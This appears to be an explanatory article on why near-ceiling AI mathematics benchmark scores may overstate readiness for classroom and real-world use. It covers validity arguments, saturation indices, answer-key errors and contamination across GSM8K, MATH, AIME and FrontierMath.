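# Benchmark saturation in mathematics: why high AI test scores may overstate readiness for classrooms and real-world use

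## What a math benchmark score shows and what people infer from it

A mathematics benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models, mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The most capable current models, called frontier models, score close to the maximum on most standard mathematics tests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) observe in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that people often treat benchmark scores as compact summaries of what a model can do and use them to decide whether to adopt it. A school that sees a near-perfect mathematics score may conclude that the model is ready to teach mathematics. Educational testing has a well-developed theory of when a test score supports such a conclusion.

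### How a benchmark works

A math benchmark is a set of problems with an answer key that gives the correct final answer to each. A program sends the problems to the model one at a time, picks the final answer out of each response and compares it with the key. Accuracy is the share of problems on which the model's answer matches the key, so 980 matches on 1,000 problems is a score of 98%. The grader usually ignores the working, which makes grading fast and cheap and leaves little to dispute. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on this kind of exact matching.

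Four benchmarks come up constantly, and the easiest is GSM8K ("grade school math", with about 8,500 problems). Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues built it at the AI company OpenAI by hiring people to write word problems, with 7,500 set aside for training models and 1,000 for testing them (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every one. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) gives a short example: Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May. How many does she sell in total? The answer is 72.

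MATH is a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions. *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, by Skuse, reports that when MATH was new, a computer science PhD student scored around 40% on it and the best models about 5%. Researchers also use problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US contest for strong high-school students, as a benchmark. Each exam has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Entrants work without calculators, so the numbers suit hand arithmetic, and Bean and colleagues warn that success on such problems would not predict performance on larger numbers.

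FrontierMath is the hardest of the four. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted its problems, and Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation, keeps nearly all of them unpublished. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* places undergraduate to advanced graduate problems in tiers 1 to 3 and research-level mathematics in tier 4. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours.

Bean and colleagues distinguish the phenomenon a benchmark is supposed to capture, the task it sets, and the metric that scores the task. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is giving short answers to grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match. Nobody disputes that models do well on the task by that metric, but people disagree about whether high scores show multi-step mathematical reasoning and about the broader conclusions drawn from them.

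### From a score to a decision

Three American research and testing associations, in their joint professional standards, define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. Shepard (2016) starts from this definition in *Evaluating test validity*. Under it, GSM8K can be judged valid or invalid only for a specific conclusion and purpose.

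The measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this idea into a procedure. State the claim, lay out the chain of inferences that leads from the test performance to the claim, then look for evidence on each inference, starting with the shakiest. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, explain the four inferences that Kane usually names:

- **Scoring:** the recorded score reflects how well the test-taker did on the items.
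- **Generalisation:** the score reflects performance on other items of the same sort.
- **Extrapolation:** performance in the test setting reflects performance in real life.
- **Decision:** that performance is a good enough reason to act in a certain way.

In *The interpretation-use argument*, Raymond, Dai and McAllister (2024) stress that Kane offered his list of four as examples. They also stress that specialists in language testing have since split the last one into two questions, whether scores can support a decision and whether that decision benefits anyone.

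A teacher of eleven-year-olds might read that a chatbot scores 98% on GSM8K and conclude that it can help their class. The figure is realistic. In *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems*, the mathematics-education researchers Strohmaier, Van Dooren and colleagues (2025) gave 100 randomly chosen GSM8K problems to GPT-5 five times each and judged 98.0% of its answers acceptable.

Scoring turns the model's written answers into a number. That number can be wrong because the answer key is wrong, which happens more often than one might think. One of the three sample problems printed in Cobbe and colleagues' paper has an error. Tina has 36 sodas for a party of six, at which three people drink 3 each, two drink 4 each and one drinks 5. They drink 22 sodas, which leaves 14, but the printed solution adds an extra 3 and arrives at 11, so a model that solved the problem correctly would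 be marked wrong. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of their problems contain serious errors, which on a test of 1,000 problems could still mean up to 20. Harder problems are harder to check, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems. Scoring can also give a model credit it hasn't earned, because an automatic grader will accept the right number even if the reasoning is faulty. The 98% score is more reliable than most in this respect, since a researcher read and classified every answer by hand and a second rater independently coded a sample.

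The teacher generalises by using the result on those 100 problems to infer how the model would do on GSM8K-like problems in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list conditions that would justify this inference. The test items must be independent of the model, which mainly means that the model did not train on them. They must also be a random sample from one population of problems, and there must be enough of them. With 100 problems, sampling error alone means the true success rate could be anywhere from about 93% to 99%. Asking each problem five times makes the result for those problems more stable but doesn't add any new ones.

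Independence is the harder condition to meet, because GSM8K has been public since 2021. Bean and colleagues cite tests in which models did significantly worse on newly written problems of the same kind. They take this as a likely sign of contamination, meaning that benchmark problems or close copies were in a model's training data. They still call GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on grade-school math questions, but they have reservations about treating it as a measure of "logical reasoning".

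Extrapolating from benchmark scores to classroom use is a much larger inference. Benchmark items are complete and clearly worded, whereas a child may type "I don't get number 4", copy half the question, or hand over a page of working with a mistake in the second line. No GSM8K item requires a model to interact with a student. Comparing models' GSM8K scores with how well they perform with real children would help test the inference.

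Researchers have had longer to make such comparisons in image recognition, where the results are mixed. Freiesleben and Zezulka review the evidence on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. When one team rebuilt the test set using the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. Other image collections produced a similar pattern. If math benchmarks behaved this way, a teacher could use the scores to choose the better of two chatbots, but not to judge whether either one is good enough, because the level of performance would not carry over.

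When evidence that a model can teach is missing, people often rely on the benchmark's label instead. They reason that the score measures "mathematical reasoning" and that teaching mathematics takes mathematical reasoning, so the model can teach. But *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that the reasoning scores in developers' reports are often just the share of correct final answers. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that, for abilities such as knowledge and reasoning, model rankings often agreed as strongly between tests with different labels as between tests with the same one. The word "reasoning" on a benchmark therefore gives a buyer little extra information. However, if one broad ability lies behind all these scores, a mathematics score may be evidence about abilities well beyond mathematics.

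A chatbot that performs well in class might still be a poor choice if it helps only confident readers or if students stop practising. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore ask whether the rule for acting on a score tracks real usefulness, treats subgroups fairly and avoids harmful effects on the wider system. Cook and Hatala give a medical example, the PSA blood test. It is strongly associated with prostate cancer, but doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening because it leads to needless biopsies and anxiety, and treating the cancers it finds often does not help the patient. The test remains useful for monitoring patients after treatment.

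Even four sound inferences may not combine to support a conclusion. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that people assemble evidence from separate studies and miss the gaps because the studies use the same word for different things. A developer and a customer may both say "the model", but the customer is using a product built on top of the one the developer tested, with its own instructions, search tools and users. Reynolds gives the example of legal research tools, which vendors advertised as free of hallucinations (confident inventions) because of how they had built them. A later evaluation found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. A school can learn what it needs without relying on the benchmark if it tests the actual product with its own students, under its own rules.

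### Ready for what

On this view, readiness means being fit for a specified use, with specified users and supervision, so the same model can be ready for one job but not another.

When a teacher uses a model to check the answers to a worksheet before handing it out, a GSM8K score is close to direct evidence of how well the model will do, provided the worksheet resembles GSM8K. In both cases, the model receives complete problems and produces final answers. At 98% accuracy, it would get about one answer wrong on a sheet of 50 similar problems, and the teacher can work through any answer that looks odd.

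An AI tutor working alone with a child has to do much more than solve problems correctly. It has to find out what the child has misunderstood, decide how much of the solution to reveal, and notice when the child agrees without understanding. The child is also the person least able to catch an error, and no adult is watching. The arithmetic may be easy for the model throughout, so a higher score on harder problems would be weak evidence that it can tutor well.

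An engineer who wants AI help sizing a beam can check the answer against design codes and with colleagues. But somebody still has to decide which loads matter, what to leave out and how much margin to allow, and a mistake can be expensive or dangerous. GSM8K is too easy to be much of a test of this work. FrontierMath is hard enough, but its problems are fully specified and come from fields such as number theory, analysis and algebraic geometry.

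Cook and Hatala note that a test needs more supporting evidence when a wrong decision would do more harm. By that standard, the unsupervised tutor needs much more evidence than the worksheet, for which the score is almost enough.

### The argument that scores overstate readiness

Strohmaier and colleagues warned that because models do so well on standard problems, "we risk over-estimating classroom readiness unless new benchmarks capture modelling ...". The argument has five premises when it includes teaching and professional work.

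1. Frontier models score near the ceiling. GPT-5's 98% on GSM8K is one case. Even on FrontierMath, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on tiers 1 to 3, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.
2. Near the ceiling, scores have little diagnostic value. They reveal little about which of two models is better, or about the weaknesses that either still has.
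3. The tests contain mainly standard problems with one fixed answer. A standard problem is a word problem that yields to arithmetic on the given numbers; Strohmaier and colleagues put 95 of their 100 GSM8K items in this class. Competition and research benchmarks are far harder, but they too pose complete problems with definite answers.
4. Classrooms and real work also demand robustness (correct answers when a problem is new or reworded), modelling (turning a real situation into mathematics and checking the result against it) and reflection (noticing a flawed question or a doubtful answer, and saying so). Tutors need teaching skill as well: diagnosing a student's thinking and responding so that the student learns.
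5. High scores do not guarantee these abilities.

Therefore high scores may overstate readiness.

A benchmark can still be useful after it stops distinguishing between the best models. Two models that score 98% and 99% may be impossible to tell apart, but both have met a standard, and that may be all the teacher with the worksheet needs. The extra demands matter a great deal for the tutor working alone and hardly at all for the answer checker.

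The premise about guarantees deserves the most scrutiny. As worded, it is almost bound to be true, since no test guarantees anything beyond itself. Passing a driving test, for example, does not guarantee safe driving. The argument's force depends on how closely the scores correlate with the other abilities. If the training that raised the scores also made models more robust and better at mathematical modelling, then a high score is respectable evidence of those abilities, and the conclusion calls only for ordinary caution. But if a model can score 98% and still accept a nonsensical question or talk a child out of a correct answer, a teacher who relied on the score has a real problem. The strength of the correlation may differ between robustness and teaching skill.

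## Saturation: when a test can no longer separate the strongest models

Since 2019, AI models have reached high scores on a series of mathematics benchmarks, and researchers have replaced each one with a harder one. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and their scores are statistically indistinguishable. Judging the premise that scores near the ceiling have little diagnostic value requires knowing how to measure saturation and what causes it.

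### From school arithmetic to research mathematics

Google DeepMind's Mathematics Dataset, released in 2019, was one of the first mathematics benchmarks for AI. It contains more than 100 million short, program-generated questions, such as adding a whole number to a long decimal. Skuse reports that some models scored about 35% right away and that the leading ones were above 90% by 2023. GSM8K and MATH appeared in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 92% on GSM8K about two years later. Scores on MATH took longer to rise, from 5% for the first models to 94.8% for OpenAI's o1 in 2024.

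The AIME is harder to saturate because its organisers write new problems every year. In 2025 Epoch AI sorted contest problems by difficulty and compared models at each level. Several models scored above 95% on the first 13 of the exam's 15 problems. On the last two, which are the hardest, GPT-5 led with 69%. It had solved each of them at least once in four attempts, so Epoch AI attributed the remaining gap to unreliability rather than a lack of ability.

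The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is the most prestigious mathematics contest for school students, with six problems over two sessions of four and a half hours. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six, which is silver-medal level. People first had to translate the problems into formal mathematical language, and AlphaProof took three days to solve its share. A year later, experimental models from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal level by each solving five problems within the time limit, working from the problems in ordinary language. In 2026, AI systems achieved perfect scores.

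FrontierMath was supposed to last much longer. Every model scored under 2% when the benchmark launched in November 2024, according to Digital Applied's company blog (2026). Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later set a record of 50% on tiers 1 to 3 and scored 38% on the research-level tier 4. The problem set was corrected in June 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on tier 4 of the corrected version. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's tier 4 score as 98%. The same month, the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that AI had solved every tier 4 problem at least once and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

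A test of research mathematics lasted 22 months, about as long as the test of grade-school word problems. However, the last jump, from GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% to Claude Fable 5's 87%, spans different versions of the benchmark, so the two figures alone don't show how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from a better answer key.

### What counts as saturated

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approaching the benchmark's ceiling, the best score anyone can realistically get on it. People use the term more loosely, often to mean only that a model has scored above 90%.

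If only the first condition holds, the benchmark is in stagnation. The leading models score close together but well below the maximum, and a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. In slides for *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which models scored close together until developers changed how they built models.

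With FrontierMath's tiers nearly saturated, Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom built a successor from 68 unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. A model scores a point by proving or disproving a conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and the other four systems solved none. The test barely separates the five systems, even though none of them is close to mastering it.

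Saturation also differs from human-level performance. A model that scored 60% on MATH would have beaten the PhD student who scored around 40%, but the test would still have had plenty of room to rank models. Akhtar and colleagues leave human scores out of their definition of saturation for this reason, and because good human baselines are often missing or inconsistent.

Models can saturate a test without mastering it. If five models all score about 97% on GSM8K, the test can hardly rank them, but each still gets about 40 of the 1,319 problems in the released test set wrong.

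*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) distinguishes ceiling saturation, when the strongest two or three models score around 95% or higher, from discriminative saturation, when most models score above 90%. They argue that only discriminative saturation makes a test obsolete, just as a school exam is still useful if a few students ace it. FrontierMath's tier 4 has reached ceiling saturation, but on the corrected problems GPT-5.5 scored about 75%, well below GPT-6 Astra's 98%. A school considering cheaper models could therefore still learn something from a test on which the newest models score close to 100%.

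### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turn the first of their two conditions into a number. They take the scores of the five best models on a benchmark, from s1 (the best) down to s5, and compare the gap between first and fifth with the noise in the scores. Noise comes from the limited number of problems: another set of equally hard problems would have given slightly different results. The standard error (SE) is the typical size of that variation. For a score s, written as a fraction, they calculate:

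- SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n_eff ), where n_eff = n^0.5, the square root of the number of problems
- SE of the difference = √( SE(s1)² + SE(s5)² )
- R = (s1 − s5) / SE of the difference
- index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when first and fifth place are tied, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between them grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of 0.9 or more "very high" saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 "high", 0.3 to 0.7 "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 "low", and anything less "very low".

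The textbook formula divides by n, the number of problems, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by n_eff, the square root of n. Their benchmarks range from a few dozen problems to several hundred thousand, and they took the square root so that the largest would not be rated unsaturated just because of their size. As a result, a test with 10,000 problems is treated as if it had 100.

GSM8K has 1,319 problems, and the square root of 1,319 is about 36.3. If the best model scores 97% and the fifth-best 95%, the standard error of the difference is √((0.97 × 0.03 + 0.95 × 0.05) / 36.3), or about 0.046. R is then 0.02 / 0.046, or about 0.44, and the index is about 0.83, so GSM8K would count as highly saturated. With the same scores but the full 1,319 in place of 36.3, the standard error falls to 0.0076, R rises to 2.6, and the index drops to 0.001, at the bottom of the "very low" bin.

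The same thing happens to a lesser degree on other tests. MATH-500 is a 500-problem subset of MATH, and LiveBench is a general test that its makers update regularly. Akhtar and colleagues published the square-root figures for those two, and the other figures follow from their formula.

| Benchmark | Best and fifth-best score | Problems | Index with √n | Index with full n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (example) | 97% and 95% | 1,319 | 0.83 | 0.001 |
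| MATH-500 | 99.2% and 98.2% | 500 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveBench | about 79% and 78% | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 3% and 0% | 68 | 0.78 | 0.13 |

For the GSM8K example, an ordinary significance test supports using the column based on the full n. The gap of two percentage points is 26 problems, or 2.6 standard errors, which is larger than chance would usually produce. The formula somewhat overstates the noise because it treats the two scores as independent, even though both models answered the same easy and hard problems.

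Using the full n does not make the index's labels correspond to statistical significance either. If five models had exactly equal ability and independent errors, chance alone would put about 1.6 standard errors between first and fifth. The full-n index would then be around 0.07, which counts as "low" saturation even though the test cannot separate the models at all.

Akhtar and colleagues tested this sensitivity. Replacing the square root with the full n left the order of the benchmarks much the same, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 would be an identical order), but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same bin. Ignoring test size gave a correlation of 0.88, with 23.3% staying in the same bin. Using the top three models instead of the top five gave 0.92 and 48.3%. Most moves were to a neighbouring bin, and they reasonably conclude that the ordering is stable. The index is a reasonable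 way to rank benchmarks from more to less compressed, but a poor basis for saying whether any particular benchmark is saturated.

The last two rows of the table show another gap in the index, whose formula doesn't include the ceiling. FrontierMath Erdős has a "high" index although AI has solved 3% of it. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so any tight group of leading models is automatically close to it. They acknowledge that this blurs saturation and stagnation, and they describe LiveBench's 0.99 as stagnation. Readers therefore need to see the scores alongside the index.

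### Why easy problems reveal so little

Even a perfectly scaled index would only describe the bunching. The reason for it lies in the individual problems, and item-response theory, the branch of statistics behind many school and licensing exams, explains it in a line or two. The simplest version gives each test-taker an ability and each problem a difficulty, and makes the chance p of a correct answer depend on the difference between them:

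p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

In this model, the information that one problem gives about a test-taker's ability is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. Information is the square of the rate at which p rises with ability, divided by the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. Both the rate and the variance equal p(1 − p), so the result is also p(1 − p).

Information is highest, at 0.25, when p = 50%, and falls to 0.0099 when p = 99%. It therefore takes about 25 problems at 99% to provide as much information as one at 50%. If a model had a 99% chance of solving each of GSM8K's 1,319 problems, the whole test would provide only as much information as about 52 problems that the model had a 50% chance of solving.

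Near the ceiling, real gains in ability barely move the score. This is easy to miss because the score looks precise, and a model that scores 98% will score close to 98% again on similar problems. An improvement that would lift a model from 50% to 73% on a hard test lifts it from 99% to only 99.6% on an easy one. In this statistical model, the gap between 95% and 97% in the GSM8K example reflects the same difference in ability as a gap between 50% and 63% on a harder test. The harder test would need only about 200 problems to separate the two models as clearly as GSM8K does with 1,319.

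The formula is symmetrical, so problems that are far too hard are as uninformative as those that are far too easy. At a 1% chance of success, the information is again 0.0099. Most of the systems tested on FrontierMath Erdős have roughly this chance of success, as did every model on FrontierMath at its launch. A benchmark is most useful while scores are rising, and then only for models that score near the middle of its range.

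Models with similar scores on an easy test can have very different scores on another. Arkoudas and Batzoglou compared three models on MATH-500 and on a task from their own benchmark, ProofGrid. The task asks for short proofs in a minimal logical notation that a program can check. On MATH-500, GPT-4.1 scored 87.6%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 91% and DeepSeek 3.1 91.5%. On the proof task, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 94%. They also note that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 99.5% on the 2025 AIME but usually finished in the bottom half of the 24 models they tested.

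Two explanations fit these results. MATH-500 may have been too easy to reveal a real difference in the models' mathematical ability. Or writing proofs in an unfamiliar notation may be a separate skill, in which case the MATH-500 scores accurately reflected that the models were nearly equal at contest mathematics. The comparison can't show which explanation is correct. Either way, a buyer who took the tie on MATH-500 to mean that the models were interchangeable at reasoning would have been badly wrong.

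### Which benchmarks saturate

Saturation would be less of a concern if it came from something test-makers could easily avoid, such as publishing the problems. To look for such causes, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 model reports that major developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and added others to fill gaps, for a total of 60, including GSM8K, MATH-500, AIME 2025 and FrontierMath. A team of 23 researchers then recorded each benchmark's features, including its age, its size and how its makers wrote the problems.

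Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above. The conclusion that nearly half are saturated has the same problems as the index. The count includes stagnating benchmarks, and it depends on using the square root of n. With the full n, R rises for every benchmark where first and fifth place differ, so the number of highly saturated benchmarks could only stay the same or fall.

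A benchmark's age and size had the most consistent links with saturation when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the features together. Taken alone, the age trend was weak and not statistically significant, with 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old highly saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old. They suggest that developers keep optimising against a fixed target until the scores converge, which is plausible, but they say they cannot identify the mechanism from their data. The link with size is partly arithmetic, because the formula for the saturation index includes the number of problems and gives a larger test a lower index for the same scores.

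Surprisingly, benchmarks with open-ended answers were as saturated as multiple-choice ones. Tests in several languages looked more resistant to saturation, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which may explain the gap. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of a comparable age, though Akhtar and colleagues warn that age may still account for some of their advantage.

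They also did not detect any protection against saturation from keeping test problems private, and they advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone. The advice may be sound, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Comparing 4 benchmarks with 56 would reveal only a very large effect, so the finding is weak evidence that privacy has no effect.

FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, yet tier 4 went from very difficult for AI models to nearly saturated in under two years. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has access to most of the problems and many of the solutions, which raises the possibility of contamination. Epoch AI withheld some problems from OpenAI to check for this. On tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of the 20 that it didn't, the opposite of what a leak would produce. With only 48 problems in total, even that 30-point difference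 was not statistically significant.

*Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also grades benchmarks, but on the broader question of whether a test is still worth using. It graded 158 benchmarks from 0 to 1, using results that developers had reported for 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. About a third of a benchmark's grade comes from how well it separates models, a little more than a third from how much room is left above current scores, and the rest from the number of capable models with a reported result on it.

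GSM8K scored 0.22 and ranked 140th, while FrontierMath scored 0.51 and ranked 14th. Most of the gap comes from how much room each test leaves for higher scores, a measure on which GSM8K got 0.09 and FrontierMath 0.61. The data end in April 2026, before Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath and before Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra were released, so the 0.61 is out of date.

Zhu and colleagues' ranking of the AIME shows how much such a grade depends on which models take the test. The 2025 exam ranked 16th and the 2026 exam 146th, although they are the same kind of exam. Sixty-one models, some of them weak, had reported scores on the 2025 problems, and those scores were well spread out. Only six had reported scores on the 2026 problems, averaging about 94%. New problems that are no harder than the old ones won't separate the strongest models for long.

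### False ceilings

All of this assumes that the answer key is correct. If it has mistakes, a perfect model will score below 100%, and the mistakes matter more as models improve. Suppose a test has 1,000 problems and 20 wrong answers in its key, the upper end of the error rate that Cobbe and colleagues estimated for GSM8K. A perfect model would score 98%. A model that scores 97% is marked wrong on 30 problems, 10 of which are real mistakes. A model that scores 96% is marked wrong on 40, 20 of which are real mistakes. The second model made twice as many real mistakes as the first, but its reported error count is only a third higher. A model could score above 98% only by reproducing some of the key's errors.

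Researchers have re-checked GSM8K for this reason and released a corrected test set called GSM8K-Platinum. The most detailed evidence of the problem comes from Omni-MATH, a harder benchmark of 4,428 Olympiad-level problems on which the best models were scoring around 85%. For *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge* (Ballon, Algaba and colleagues, 2026), a mathematician with a PhD read the entire set twice.

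The team edited 647 problems (14.6%), in many cases only to repair the formatting or restore missing information. They marked 247 (5.6%) as unsuitable for automatic grading against a fixed answer. Some of these required a proof, but the answer key contained only a phrase such as "Yes, proven". Others required an estimate, which the original contest had scored by how close it was to the true value. One of GPT-5's estimates would have earned 18.44 out of 20 points in the contest, but the automatic grader marked it wrong. Another problem required the perimeter of "the figure shown" but included no figure. GPT-5 replied with a request for the missing figure, which the grader also marked wrong because the answer key gave 23.

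Omni-MATH's answers can be long formulas, so grading them requires recognising the same answer written in different forms. The benchmark comes with a language model, Omni-Judge, to do this. Ballon and colleagues ran five leading models on the 4,181 problems that remained after the audit, then had both Omni-Judge and a newer model, GPT-5 mini, grade the answers. Switching graders changed the ranking and moved Gemini 3 Pro into first place. The two graders disagreed most on the hardest problems, where the choice of grader shifted one model's score by 12 percentage points.

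Two mathematicians then examined 100 of the 338 cases in which the graders had disagreed about an answer from GPT-5. Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of the examined cases where neither the problem nor its answer key was faulty. Usually it had marked equal expressions as different, once because GPT-5 had simplified a fraction differently. The sample excludes cases where both graders made the same mistake, so GPT-5 mini's own error rate remains unknown.

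Fourteen of the 100 cases were faults in the benchmark that the audit had missed. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The answer key lists four pairs, all made of 1s, 2s and 3s. But 9 and 2 also work, since 9 × 2 − 1 is 17 and 81 + 4 is 85, which is five times 17. GPT-5 found the complete solution, but GPT-5 mini, which was told to treat the key as correct, marked it wrong.

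FrontierMath may have had the most consequential false ceiling. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reported that GPT-5 solved 29% of the tier 1 to 3 problems on a single attempt and 46% at least once in 32 attempts. Each doubling of attempts added less than the one before, and the solve rate seemed to be levelling off below 50%. Across all the models and runs, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once, and these results looked like a limit on what the models could do.

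Epoch AI announced in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The correction a month later changed 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Digital Applied argues from the pattern of scores before and after the correction that the errors had mostly caused correct answers to be marked wrong. If so, errors in the answer key probably caused part of the 2025 plateau. Epoch AI has not published a problem-by-problem comparison that would confirm or refute this, and some faulty problems may have been solvable as marked. Still, the episode suggests that a plateau in scores may not show the limit of a technology. The scores here appear to have understated what the models could do, contrary to the general worry that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities.

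Faulty problems matter more as a test nears saturation, because only the few problems that strong models still miss can separate those models, and these problems are the most likely to be faulty. A one-point leaderboard gap at 97% may reflect a difference in mathematical ability, or it may reflect which model happened to misread a garbled question the same way its author did.

### When saturation means that a task is solved

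However, tests are supposed to become easy for those who have learned the material. If everyone in a class scores 97% on fractions, the class has learned fractions. Akhtar and colleagues agree that when a valid benchmark is saturated, the task can be considered "solved", and they call saturation neutral in itself.

For GSM8K, which Bean and colleagues consider generally valid for grade-school questions, the reply is strong. Models from several competing companies now score almost perfectly on it, so researchers can no longer use it to rank them, but this does not make the models any less capable.

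A benchmark is valid only for a particular conclusion. Saturated scores on GSM8K may show that models can solve clearly worded grade-school problems, but not that they have mastered mathematical reasoning. Akhtar and Reuel describe saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems as the worst case, because it makes people falsely confident that a question about ability has been settled.

Calling a benchmark "solved" also requires a closer look at the failures, because two quite different models can both score 98%. One makes a random slip on one problem in fifty, so asking again will usually correct it. The other always fails on some narrow kind of problem, such as those with a remainder that has to be rounded up, and gets the rest right. If that kind makes up 2% of GSM8K, or 26 problems, the two models get the same score. Akhtar and colleagues warn that a single accuracy figure can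 hide this sort of variation between subskills. A child who spends the week on these remainder problems would get a wrong answer from the second model every time.

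## Robustness: whether a score survives new and altered questions

A model that makes random mistakes and a model that always fails on remainder problems can earn the same score on GSM8K. To find out what kind of mistakes a model makes, researchers write new problems of the same kind, change the names or numbers in an old problem, or add a sentence that shouldn't affect the answer. A robust model gets all of these right. The argument's fifth premise was that high scores do not guarantee the abilities that classrooms and real work demand. If high-scoring models are nearly always robust, that premise matters much less for robustness than for the other abilities.

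### New problems of the same kind

Language models learn from internet text, which includes popular benchmarks and their answers. A model that has trained on a test problem may repeat the answer without being able to solve the problem. This contamination can also be indirect, as Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues point out in *MathArena* (2025). A developer that uses a benchmark score to choose between versions of a model is fitting the model to that benchmark, even if none of the problems enter the training data.

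Developers often delete training text that shares long strings of words with a benchmark, but a paraphrase can get past this filter. Outsiders can rarely inspect the training data, so they look for signs of contamination in the model's behavior.

The most direct method is to write a matching test that no model can have seen. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems, without help from AI. In one problem, the solver must find the price at which Lee should sell each of 6 shares, bought for $40 each, to make $24 in total (the answer is $44).

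A lower score on the new test could mean only that the new problems were harder. To check this, Zhang and colleagues asked people to pick out the one new problem from a set of five. People chose correctly 21.8% of the time, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.4 new problems, compared with 4.1 old ones. Two older models that had not trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both tests.

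In mid-2024, the models with the largest drops scored about 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8K. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families showed a gap, while the leading GPT, Gemini and Claude models showed little or none. Zhang and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the exact text of GSM8K's test problems, because models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they have trained on. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger gaps, but the link was only moderate (a squared rank correlation of 0.36). Memorisation probably explains part of the gap.

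Even the contaminated models could solve new problems. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of GSM1k. Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have cleaned the training data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore lean towards thinking that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if the test has leaked.

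Mathematics contests supply new problems every year. Balunović and colleagues run models on them within hours or days of each contest, four times per problem, and flag any model released after it. They also compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, using human results to adjust for difficulty. A model that matches a given percentile of human entrants on one exam should match about the same percentile on the other. Most models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 exam than this predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored nearly 60 points higher. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent tournament whose problems are less likely to be in training data.

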